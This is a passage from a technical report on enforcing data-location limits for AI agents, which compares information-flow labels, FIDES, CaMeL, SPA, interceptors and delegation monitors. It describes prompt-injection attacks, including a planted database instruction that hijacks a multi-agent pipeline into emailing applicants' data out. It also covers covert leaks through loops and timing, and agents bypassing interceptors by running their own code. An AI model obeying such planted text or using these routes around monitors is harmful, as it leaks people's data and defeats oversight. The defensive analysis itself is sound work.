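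The paper doesn't give a separate score for data protection in its text. It reports that putting the relevant articles of law, including several from the GDPR, into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and telling it to comply made a negligible difference. General rules had a large effect in PhantomPolicy, perhaps because they described the organisation's own policies, whereas an article of the GDPR leaves the agent to decide whether voice detection is necessary for a summary.

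The test's design partly explains the low scores. The agent's instructions were to be as comprehensive as it could and not to ask for permission, which encourages it to switch everything on. The marking is also stricter than the law. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR can allow some of the actions marked as violations, for example where the insurer has a legitimate interest. In the worst category, the agent called the tool the task needed in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers discarded the rest.

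The models are also several generations old. OpenAI had moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 by the time of CRM-Agent-Bench. In that benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81.3% of all tasks correctly, while GPT-4.1 Nano, a smaller relative of the model in the EU test, tied for last place at 64.3%. The benchmark measures customer-service work, so its scores don't show how a current model would do on the EU tasks. The 55% figure is best treated as a record of performance in mid-2025.

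None of the ten data-protection requests tests a cross-border transfer. One is to retrieve customers' data for a "partner company we fully trust", and the marking scheme doesn't depend on which country the partner is in.

### How little has been tested on location

The experiments above all measure limits that resemble a location limit in some respect. The table sets each beside a similar case in Frankfurt.

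| Study | What decided whether the action was allowed | Similar case in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Gong | hidden facts about documents, contacts and the conversation | a summary of A and B goes to Detroit |
| Tian and colleagues | the status of each item | an uncleared drawing follows a cleared one |
| Lee and colleagues | a missing approval or consent, or a hold | the transfer rule is in the company handbook |
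| Okamoto and colleagues | the supplier's certificate | the only permitted endpoint is slower or dearer |
| Jiang and Tang | explicit constraints on a task | the permitted route would miss a deadline |
| Dong and colleagues | the purpose and destination of personal details | a repair form demands the customer's name |
| Banerjee and colleagues | the tools and records off limits for a task | the agent uses another customer's record |
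| Lichkovski and colleagues | the kind of personal data | the agent retrieves more of A than it needs |

The benchmark in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (November 2026) does include location, and takes its limits from data laws in the EU, China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Each task gives the agent enough permitted tools to finish, so it can obey without leaving its work incomplete, unlike in Unfinished-Bench. The agent also gets tempting tools that it doesn't need. A model judges only whether the agent completed the task, while fixed rules check the tool calls for violations. But cross-border transfer is one of the benchmark's smallest categories. Disclosure to third parties has hundreds of entries, while cross-border transfer has at most three samples, which is too few to establish a failure rate for any model.

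Broader privacy tests have a related gap. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, no benchmark follows an agent through a database, a document store, tools, memory and other agents under one stated privacy policy. In the survey's example, an agent reads a value from a database, saves it in memory and later forwards it to another agent. An agent could pass a separate test of each part and still leak the value along that path. In Frankfurt, such a leak would be the note from record A resurfacing a week later in a task about drawing B.

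The company can use the methods in these studies to build its own small location test. It could start with pairs of tasks that differ only in the recipient's country, such as sending the same invented customer record to a colleague in Dublin and to one in Detroit. The agent should complete the first and decline the second. Without the permitted transfer, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

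The company should then run each pair in several versions: with no rule, with the rule in a document, with the rule in the request, and with the permitted countries written beside the record. If violations disappear only in the last version, the company knows it can't rely on the model to match the rule to the record. Further versions could add an urgent customer, a form that requires the customer's name, or an earlier transfer that was correct.

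To score the agent, the company should record what each tool receives. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests whether agents use personal data only for the purpose at hand, does this with simulated business systems that log every value the agent sends them. The same approach would catch a record that the agent sends in an attachment but doesn't mention in its closing message. It would miss a switch of the model endpoint to Virginia, because that doesn't involve a tool call.

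The company also needs many runs of each version. Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition 25 times and found that the uncertainty around a single result was about 20 percentage points wide. A model that sent record A to Detroit in one run in twenty could easily complete 25 runs without a violation.

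## Labelling data and carrying the labels through the model

In the tests by Tian and colleagues, writing each item's status beside it removed most of the harm caused by a misleading precedent. But a model can still ignore a status it has read, so a stricter design leaves the decision to software outside the model. Every piece of data carries a machine-readable label that specifies where it may go. The software passes these limits on to anything derived from the data and checks them before anything leaves. Researchers developed this method, called information-flow control, long before language models existed.

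### Secrecy, integrity and location

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, summarise the central rule, which is that each value has a security class and information may move only where the order of the classes permits. "Secret" ranks above "public", so public text may go into a secret file but secret text may not go into a public one. A medical secret and a military secret may have entirely different readers, so neither class ranks above the other, and a report that draws on both belongs to a class above the two. In a lattice, any two classes have a join, which is the lowest class at least as strict as both.

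*Expressing and Enforcing Location Requirements in the Cloud using Information Flow Control* (Pasquier and Powles, 2015) applies the idea to geography. Ordinary access control checks a user who opens a file but doesn't control what happens to the contents afterwards. The paper's design gives every running program and file two labels. The secrecy label governs where information may go, so a program labelled "location-EU" for secrecy can send data only to programs cleared for EU data. The integrity label governs where information may come from, so a program labelled "location-EU" for integrity can receive data only from programs with the same integrity label. A program with both labels exchanges data only within the EU.

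The reason to restrict where data comes from is less obvious. Pasquier and Powles give the example of a cloud provider that processes European and American data together, which may give one country's authorities a reason to demand all of it. An integrity label keeps the American data out of the European program. The Frankfurt company could use one to keep US-controlled drawings out of a general document store, so that their export limits don't apply to the whole store.

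The cloud's operating system enforces the labels, so a customer's application needs no changes and a bug in it can't remove the labels. Data can leave its region only through declassification, a deliberate and authorised loosening of the label, for example after encryption. Pasquier and Powles work through scenarios and don't report measurements. They mention the main condition in passing, when they say that EU data can't leave the EU "assuming correct labelling". Their scheme also needs the labels to mean the same thing in different clouds.

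### Intersecting the permitted countries

For the Frankfurt agent, the label of a piece of data x can simply be the set of countries where x may go, written L(x). Two rules are then enough:

- If z is derived from x and y, then L(z) = L(x) ∩ L(y), the countries that appear in both sets.
- Data z may go to country d only if d is in L(z).

A smaller set is a stricter label, and the empty set, the strictest, permits no destination. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to sets of permitted readers. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text derived from both. An email to several people is allowed only if each of them may read its contents.

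Suppose the agent opens all three Frankfurt items in one session and then writes to the colleague in Dublin, using only record A. The software could keep one label for the whole session or a separate label for each value.

| Step | Label of this value | One label for the session |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer record A | Germany, France, Ireland | Germany, France, Ireland |
| Read turbine drawing B | Germany, United States | Germany |
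| Read payment record C | Germany, India | Germany |
| Draft a reply from A alone | Germany, France, Ireland | Germany |
| Send the reply to Dublin | allowed | blocked |

The shared label blocks a lawful email, whereas separate labels allow it only if the software can confirm that the reply came from A alone.

The session's set can shrink to a single country, but it can't become empty if every read was lawful. Let a be the country where the agent runs. Reading an item xᵢ brings it to a, which is lawful only if a is in L(xᵢ). If all n reads were lawful, a is in every one of these sets and therefore in the session's set, L(x₁) ∩ L(x₂) ∩ … ∩ L(xₙ). The agent can then keep working where it is.

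If Germany ever drops out of the session's set, the company therefore knows that either an earlier read broke a rule or a label is wrong. The same argument applies to the country where the model endpoint is located, because the endpoint receives the whole context.

The proof assumes that labels stay the same, but record C's label changes. Its copy may stay in Germany for only 24 hours, after which its set shrinks to India. A session that still holds A, B and C then has an empty set, and the company has to delete C and anything derived from it.

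Listing only countries is also too coarse for some rules. Drawing B, for example, may go only to cleared people in the United States. The sets can instead list approved receivers, such as "model provider, Frankfurt" or "cleared engineer, Detroit", and are intersected in the same way. Rules about what the data may be used for still need a separate check.

### Why labels pile up

Like the database methods, label tracking in ordinary programs relies on exactly defined operations, so each result can be traced to the values that produced it. A language model's output, however, may depend on anything in its context. A reply to Dublin might refer only to the customer's service history, yet describe the fault as a worn third-stage bearing because the model had seen drawing B.

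The cautious solution is to give every output the combined label of everything in the context. This never misses a dependency, but in Frankfurt the label allows only Germany after two reads and stays that way until the session ends.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this caution reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. In tests where no outsider had planted instructions in the data, a basic agent using GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. When the software added labels in the cautious way and blocked forbidden calls, the average fell to 42%.

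Giving the model less input can produce a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the combined labels of those messages because the model generated it without the others, although the choice of messages still depended on all of them. For the Dublin reply, the company could make a new model call that contains only record A. FIDES, CaMeL and SPA, three systems built for agents, generalise this approach by keeping restricted data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

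### FIDES: hiding data behind names

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels every message, tool result and tool argument, down to single fields such as an email's subject. Each label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

To apply it in Frankfurt, the company would replace the readers with countries. A new session has no restricted data in it, so its context may go anywhere. When the agent fetches record A, adding the record would narrow that label. FIDES therefore stores the record as a variable and shows the planning model only a name, such as "record_A". The model then has three options:

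- It can pass the name to a tool. The software fills in the contents and checks their label, so an email containing record A may go to Dublin but not to Detroit.
- It can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the variable and summarise it, for example. The summary becomes a new variable with record A's label. Researchers call this second model quarantined.
- It can open the variable. The contents then enter the context, which from that point may go only to Germany, France and Ireland.

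As long as the planning model doesn't open the variables, its next call could go to Virginia without including record A. The quarantined model does read the record, so it has to run in a permitted country.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that data doesn't flow directly to a receiver that its label excludes. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could work out from the agent's choice and order of tool calls, or from timing and message size.

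The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In tests with planted instructions, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with checks. Hiding the data recovered some of the lost tasks, bringing the average to 50%. But in the travel tasks, where the checks rarely blocked anything, FIDES did much worse than the basic agent because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. A better model reduces this problem. With OpenAI's o1 and no checks, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of the basic agent. Both models are now old, so these figures probably overstate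 the loss with current models.

FIDES doesn't show the planning model which calls the checks will block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that information in a version called Prudentia. Prudentia shows the model its context's label and each tool's policy, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without needing a person's approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The agent can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data once, so the person doesn't have to approve each action that follows from it. In the paper's example, a harmless email lists ten jobs, and approving the email once replaces ten tool-call approvals.

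In these experiments, FIDES treated model calls as harmless and checked only tool calls, but for the Frankfurt company the model call is the transfer most likely to break location limits. Costa and colleagues note that the check can instead run before every action, including model calls, and the company would need that version. FIDES also hid data only when it was untrusted, never because of who could read it, so the tests did not measure how well a model works when location labels hide most of its data.

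The third feature is the policy for tools that send data out. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, a call to such a tool could go ahead if all recipients were allowed to read the data or if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision to send it. The second condition assumes that an agent free from untrusted influence intends what it does. That makes sense as a defense against attackers, but it would let an honest agent send record A to Detroit by mistake. A transfer rule therefore always has to require that all recipients are allowed to read the data.

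### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from data more strictly. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. The planning model receives only this request and the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, uses a quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the reminder there.

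A special interpreter runs the program and records which variables each variable was derived from. Each variable carries tags for its sources and permitted readers, and each tool has a policy that the interpreter checks before calling it. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so the policy for sending might require a known address or the user's approval. Instructions hidden in the email can corrupt the address, but they can't add a step to the program. At most, the data can determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows.

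This design's inventors noted an added privacy benefit that also helps control where data goes. The planning model never receives the results of tool calls, so neither does the company that runs it. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be smaller, and Willison points out that it could run on the user's own machine. The Frankfurt company could therefore use a powerful planning model in Virginia while a small model in Frankfurt reads records A and C. But anything in the request itself goes to Virginia, so the request must not contain restricted data. The complaint from Lyon would have to enter the program as data for the quarantined model to read.

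*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks. The 67% figure dates from the first half of 2025 and isn't comparable with the FIDES scores because the experiments used different set-ups. Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

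Planning in advance also limits which tasks the agent can do. If the agent can learn that it needs drawing B only by reading record A, a CaMeL program can fetch the drawing only if the planning model has already written a branch for that case.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller warn that these will become duplicated and inconsistent in an organisation with hundreds of tools. Running two models also costs more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared the defences on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. CaMeL used 2.95 million input tokens (the word fragments that models read), about 1.6 times as many as an undefended agent, and FIDES used 51.7 million. The models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Screen-based work involves many large observations, so the gap may be smaller for an agent that reads database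 records.

### Losing the label between agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent could ask a database agent for information and a notification agent to send messages. The user wanted Julie to receive a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, and the researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

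The first two agents behaved correctly, because each handled the database's contents as a variable and never passed them to its planning model. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. An agent's planning model takes the request as trusted input, so it treated the planted instruction as an order from the user. The notification agent wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

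The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the data keeps its record of origin. In their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models. All three versions ran without policies on who may read what, so the figures measure only resistance to hijacking.

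The Frankfurt company could lose a location label in the same way even without an attacker. If the support agent pastes payment record C into its request to the Bangalore sub-agent, the sub-agent receives the text without the label and may pass it to a model in Singapore. A separate data channel would carry the label {Germany, India} along with the record. But the Indian service company runs the sub-agent, so the label helps only if that company's software reads and enforces it.

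### SPA: checking the whole plan and remembering the labels

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results from one request to the next. As in CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a simple language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have the quarantined model read something, show something to the user, branch, and repeat. Before the first step runs, a checker calculates the label of every value in the plan. If any tool call would break a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the model try again, because repeated attempts could become a search for a gap in the checks.

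SPA stores each result with its label. The next time the planning model runs, it receives only a description of the stored result, such as "service history for the current customer", and a plan that retrieves the result also retrieves its label. This fixes the memory problem in the Frankfurt inventory. A note based on record A would still have the label {Germany, France, Ireland} a week later, and SPA would reject a plan to include it in an email to Detroit. If a plan would show the user an item that their screen isn't cleared for, SPA blanks it out and shows the rest, which would suit an employee who is travelling.

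The checker also tracks indirect flows. Suppose a plan contains the step "if record A shows an earlier failure, order a part from Detroit". The order may contain nothing from A, but the supplier could infer the failure from receiving it. SPA gives every step inside a branch the label of the branch's condition, so A's limits apply to the order and the checker rejects the plan.

The label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, where later requests depend on earlier results. In these conversations, the checks reduced the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%. They added little security on these tests because planning in advance had already reduced successful attacks to 0.4% for single requests and 0.3% for conversations. With the checks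 on, the rates were 0.0% and 0.2%.

That would be a poor trade-off for a company worried only about planted instructions. But the comparison doesn't show whether it would also be a poor one for complying with transfer rules, because AgentDojo doesn't count cases where an agent's plan sends data to the wrong country without the influence of planted instructions.

The drop in completed tasks is also a poor guide to how many tasks would fail with location labels. Girrens and Wang attribute it mainly to the trust labels, which stopped plans from using outside information in important actions. Many banking tasks failed in FIDES for the same reason, because the agent had to read a file and then act on it. A company could leave out the trust labels and check only destinations. Costa and colleagues point out that this would still block the forbidden flow, though a planted instruction could take over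 the agent. An attacker with a mailbox in Germany could then receive record A without breaking the country rule, so the company would still need its limits on recipients. None of these papers measures how many tasks an agent completes with destination checks alone.

Checking a plan in advance makes location limits harder to handle because the checker has to label a tool's result before the tool has run. Each tool therefore has a fixed minimum label for its output. If one customer's record may go to Ireland and another's may not, a tool that can fetch either needs the stricter label for both. FIDES avoids this problem by reading the label from the record after fetching it. In SPA, the company could reduce the problem by providing a separate tool for each group of customers with the same limits.

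### NeuroTaint: reconstructing the flow afterwards

Taint tracking marks data from a chosen source and follows the mark into everything derived from that data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which does this from an agent's log after the agent has finished. The planning model sees all the data as usual, and NeuroTaint never blocks a call, so it doesn't prevent the agent from completing tasks but also can't guarantee that data stays where it is allowed.

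The company first lists its sources, such as a customer database, and its sinks, the points at which data leaves, such as email. NeuroTaint records which sources could have reached each sink, including through notes that the agent saved in an earlier session. It then looks for evidence that the data did reach the sink, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It adds a unique code to the text from each source and searches for that code in what the agent sends.
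2. It looks for stretches of text that the source and the message share.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts numerically, which can reveal a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison passage by passage, so that one sentence from a long document doesn't get lost.

If NeuroTaint finds no match, it replaces the source's text with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the decision even though none of its text appears in the message.

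Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, half with a real flow from source to sink and half without. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which the researchers used as a detector for comparison, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint added a quarter of a second per unit of execution.

That comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. Its false alarms came mainly from treating any path from a source to a sink as a flow, which is what a cautious blocking system should do when the model might have used the data. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to them. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses.

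NeuroTaint cannot be the only control on transfers. Each of its 13 misses would be a forbidden transfer that nobody noticed, and it finds the other flows only after they have happened. It is more useful for checking another system. If FIDES allowed an email to Detroit and NeuroTaint later finds record A's contents in it, the company knows that a label was missing or wrong.

### Wrong labels

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA enforce whatever labels they receive. If a clerk mistakenly marks drawing B with Germany, the United States and India, the software will let it go to Bangalore every time. The alarm described earlier catches only some of these errors. It catches a label that wrongly omits Germany as soon as the Frankfurt agent reads the item, but it misses a label that lists an extra country, because that causes no conflict.

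The benchmark results are weak evidence about this risk, because the researchers worked with nearly ideal labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore came from the list of attacks that FIDES then had to stop. No attack succeeded, which shows that the enforcement works once the labels are right. Costa and colleagues also treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, while acknowledging that others may have received it since. Girrens and Wang list wrong policies as a limitation of SPA and leave measuring their effect to future work.

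By default, FIDES treats the user's own message as trusted and public, which in Frankfurt would mean that it may go anywhere. If an employee pasted the Lyon customer's complaint into a request, the complaint would lose all its restrictions. SPA gives each request a label that the company can set. A safe default is to allow any unlabelled data, including requests, only in the country where the agent runs. The worst result is then an unnecessary block, unless the data was never allowed in that country.

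### Indirect flows and paraphrase

FIDES doesn't block indirect flows, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't block all of them either. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts an outside address once for each unit of a secret number. The messages are empty, but anyone with the server's log can count them to learn the number. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one fact each time, and the length of a delay can also reveal information. In Frankfurt, a program might query an American parts catalogue once for every earlier failure in record A. SPA would label those queries correctly, but it doesn't cover lower-level signals such as timing.

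How much a leak through branches and loops matters depends on who can observe it. An attacker can design a loop that reveals a whole record one piece at a time. But when an honest agent queries a parts catalogue, the catalogue's operator might learn that some turbine has failed three times, which may not be personal data without a customer's name. A company with limited resources should secure the direct flows first and reserve strict rules on branches and loops for its most sensitive data.

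Paraphrase affects the blocking systems much less, because their labels don't depend on the wording. If the quarantined model summarises record A, translates it or turns it into a table, the result keeps A's label. NeuroTaint has to recognise the content, and ten of its 13 misses occurred where repeated rewording or delayed reuse had weakened the resemblance. The company would also need to test NeuroTaint on French complaints that the agent answers in German, since matching meaning across languages may be harder.

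The labels are lost when data leaves the software that tracks them. When the colleague in Dublin reads the reply and types a summary of it into a message to Detroit, the new message has no label, and nothing in FIDES, CaMeL or SPA connects it to record A.

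## Blocking forbidden transfers outside the model

A label stops a transfer only if some part of the system checks it before the data leaves. The Frankfurt company could put that check in the software that carries out tool calls, in the database, or at the edge of its network. It could also keep all its computing in Germany, which would leave fewer transfers to check.

| Control | What it can see | What it misses |
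|---|---|---|
| Tool interceptor | the tool, recipient and content of each call | model calls, the final answer, and anything the agent's own code sends directly |
| Database rules | which rows went into a query result | what the agent does with the result |
| Network boundary | the address each machine contacts | encrypted contents, the mailbox behind a mail server, and a provider's move to Virginia behind an unchanged address |
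| Placement in Germany | nothing, but it removes many transfers | emails sent abroad, viewing from abroad, and foreign orders to a supplier |

A tool interceptor is a program that receives each tool call from the agent and either carries it out or refuses it. It fills the gap that Guda and colleagues found between a model's decision to call a tool and the tool's effect.

### Sentinel: trying the transfer on a copy

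Wu and Gong built Sentinel to catch the violations in PhantomPolicy. It checks tool calls against a graph of the organisation's contacts, documents, projects and groups, which also holds the attributes that the agent never sees.

Suppose the support agent has read record A and drawing B and now tries to email the engineer in Detroit, whom the export-control office has cleared for the drawing. Sentinel let both reads go ahead, but it added each item to a list of the session's sources. It then handles the email in five phases:

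1. **Translate.** Sentinel finds the engineer in the graph and turns the email into two proposed links, "A flows to the engineer" and "B flows to the engineer".
2. **Fork.** It creates a temporary copy of the graph.
3. **Mutate.** It adds the two links to the copy and leaves the original unchanged.
4. **Check.** It tests its rules on the copy. The link from B passes. The link from A fails, because A's list of countries doesn't include the United States.
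5. **Decide.** The most severe result applies, with "block" ahead of "ask the user" and "ask the user" ahead of "allow". Sentinel blocks the email and gives the reason.

The company would have to write the country rule itself, since Sentinel's seven rules use categories such as "internal" and "external". Adding it wouldn't weaken the others, because an action has to pass every rule.

Sentinel would block this email even if it contained only the drawing. Like a single session label, it treats every message as if it could contain information from anything the agent has read.

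Across 599 agent runs, Sentinel was 93.0% accurate, compared with 68.8% for a scanner that checked only visible content. Sentinel wrongly stopped 5 harmless runs and missed 37 of 304 violations. In 10 of those misses it asked the user, which Wu and Gong counted as a failure to block. The scanner was a simple word filter, so the comparison is weak evidence of how commercial products would perform.

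The 93.0% is also a best case, because Sentinel had the benchmark's full world model, which contains every relevant fact about every contact and document. With the full world model, Sentinel caught every violation in one test set, but it caught an average of 86.8% when Wu and Gong removed a random tenth of the entries, and 51.6% when they removed half. Removing only the best-connected outside contact lowered the catch rate by 23.3 percentage points. Without the labels that separate internal from external, Sentinel caught only 40%.

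In Frankfurt, the equivalent of that label is the receiver's country, which the company doesn't have for the translation tool. Keeping such facts complete and current will probably take more work than writing the rules.

### FlowSeal: a second model that the agent can't skip

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that tries to avoid needless blocks by examining what a message contains. FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients, and an interceptor tracks which of these records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor allows it if the recipient is trusted and blocks it if the recipient is banned. For any other recipient, the interceptor calls a separate model, the content checker, which receives only the protected records and the proposed message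 and returns "safe" or "blocked". The agent can't skip this step, and the checker never sees the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent.

In the tests, outsiders tried to get an agent to reveal someone's private records, often by presenting the disclosure as ordinary work. FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items, depending on the attack. The best of five defences that relied on instructions to a model leaked between 13.3% and 54.7% under the paper's three new attacks. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9% with that defence. When Shim and colleagues switched off FlowSeal's interceptor but kept its instructions and checker, leakage in one of the new attacks rose from 0.5% to 28.4%.

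The harmless tasks involved general advice and didn't require private records, so the 72.4% doesn't show how well FlowSeal handles permitted transfers. A separate test measured this with a data owner who would consent if asked. FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of these authorised disclosures, while four instruction-based defences completed between 61.0% and 85.6%. Its agent asked for consent less often. This is a serious drawback for the Frankfurt company, because part of its agent's job is to send drawings to cleared engineers. The company's rules already list who may receive what, so its agent might not need to ask each time, but the tests don't show how much that would help.

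FlowSeal would need two changes in Frankfurt. It lets trusted recipients receive anything, so it would need to limit which records each recipient can get. The Detroit engineer, for example, is allowed to receive the drawing but not the customer record. The content checker would also have to run in Germany, because it reads the full text of every protected record that may have influenced the message. Using a checker in Virginia would send those records to Virginia.

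### Rules about the agent's path

Sentinel and FlowSeal both remember what the agent has read. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, extend this to policies over everything the agent has done so far. They write a policy as a function

π(a, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1],

where a is the agent, P is its path (the steps it has completed), s is the step it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the next step would break the policy. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

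Ordinary permissions use only the agent and the type of action, as in "the support agent may send email". A path policy can add "but not to the United States after reading record A". One of the paper's examples blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path already contains a person's approval. The software can keep a few values and update them after every step instead of rereading the whole path. For Frankfurt, one of these values could be the set of countries where the context may still be sent.

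The framework combines n policies into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ). Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a score of about 0.40, which might block a harmless step that no single policy would have blocked. A country rule should return only 0 or 1, and a single 1 makes the score 1. Kaptein and colleagues also let an organisation choose how many expected violations to tolerate in return for completed tasks. That may suit internal policies, but the company shouldn't do this for transfers the law forbids.

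The shared record Σ can hold the running total that several agents need under the American rule on bulk data, but that total has to be exact at each check. In the implementation the paper describes, updates can reach some agents late, so two agents could each send a batch that would keep the total under the threshold on its own, and together push it over.

This approach also treats a model call as a step, whereas Sentinel checks only tool calls. An engine placed in front of the endpoint could therefore stop the switch to Virginia if Virginia has its own address. If the engine fails, nothing should go through until it is working again.

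The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which develops the implementation. *AgentLTL* (2026) offers some evidence on how agents respond to rules about the order of their steps. After a block and a warning, models usually gave up the forbidden call, and they repeated it only 4.08% of the time even for the type of rule with the worst result.

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run code could bypass the engine by writing a program that contacts a server directly.

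### Rules in the database

Database rules apply however the agent writes its query, including in code. The rules in *Data Flow Control* can also use data from other tables, such as a list of users or consents. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst can read a bank's advisory data and trading data separately but not combine them. The Frankfurt company could similarly stop the agent from joining customer and payment records in any result meant for use outside Germany.

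The paper compared this enforcement with asking language models to check compliance with the same simple rules, given the query and the first 100 rows of its result. The database applied the rules correctly and was orders of magnitude faster. But it checks only one query at a time, and the agent can still paste a permitted result into a forbidden email.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) extends the method to tool calls by treating each tool's inputs and outputs as database tables. A pending email becomes a proposed new row, and the software checks the row's sources before sending the email. A rule could require that the recipient's address come from the table of engineers cleared for that drawing.

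They also measured how the response to a violation affects the agent's work. The test used AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions in shopping, software and everyday tasks, with the model Qwen3 235B. Blocking reduced successful attacks to about zero whatever happened next, but the effect on the user's task varied widely:

| Response to a violation | Change in task success |
|---|---|
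| End the task | −36.2% |
| Send a general warning and let the agent try again | −10.5% |
| Name the broken rule and the permitted sources, then let it try again | +6.5% |

When the company's interceptor blocks the Detroit email, it should therefore also tell the agent that record A caused the block and that the drawing may still be sent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that fixed checks can raise task success, in that case by stopping mistakes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

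The enforcement in *Environment Steering* used language models as well as fixed rules. A language model drafted most of the policies from examples that people had corrected, and some policies called a model to look for hidden instructions. On another benchmark, overly strict policies reduced the success of one model, Kimi K2.5.

### DelegateGuard: permissions that only shrink

A sub-agent needs permission to use some of the main agent's data and tools. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) describes a monitor that limits the permissions an agent can pass on. Each agent holds a grant that specifies its purpose, the labels of the data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the sinks it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation it may create. An agent can give a sub-agent a narrower grant but never a broader one.

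For payment record C, the support agent could give the Bangalore sub-agent a grant that covers only that record, one payment query and one destination, the Indian payment company. The monitor would block the sub-agent from sending C to a model in Singapore or creating another agent with permission to do so. If the company running the support agent cancelled the task, the sub-agent's grant and any grants derived from it would stop working. The company could cancel the German grants for C in the same way after 24 hours, but it would still have to delete the copies.

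Connectors, the programs that fetch data from each source, attach the labels. The connector to the payment database attaches the label to C, and a sub-agent can't remove it by describing the data as harmless. This matters because Tran-Truong and colleagues also tested a monitor that accepted whatever labels an agent declared, and a dishonest agent could leave the label off.

The main test of DelegateGuard used 45 tasks in which planted instructions told a sub-agent to misuse its access. Two small open models tried to obey in 42 and 44 of them, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In a harder set of 26 attacks, some of which stayed within the agent's permissions, three leaked data. All three used a comment on a public code repository, a destination the agent needed for its work. The paper proves that a monitor that ignores message content cannot prevent such leaks, because it cannot distinguish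 a harmless comment from one containing a secret. A plain list of permitted destinations failed to stop the same three leaks. DelegateGuard did better than the list in ten other cases, where an agent acted after its task had ended or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The monitor also enforces the original grant when the grant contains mistakes. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. In Frankfurt, the equivalent would be listing the translation tool as a permitted sink because it might be useful one day.

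DelegateGuard controls only the actions that pass through it, so, like a label, it restricts the Bangalore sub-agent only if the Indian service company installs it too.

### The network boundary

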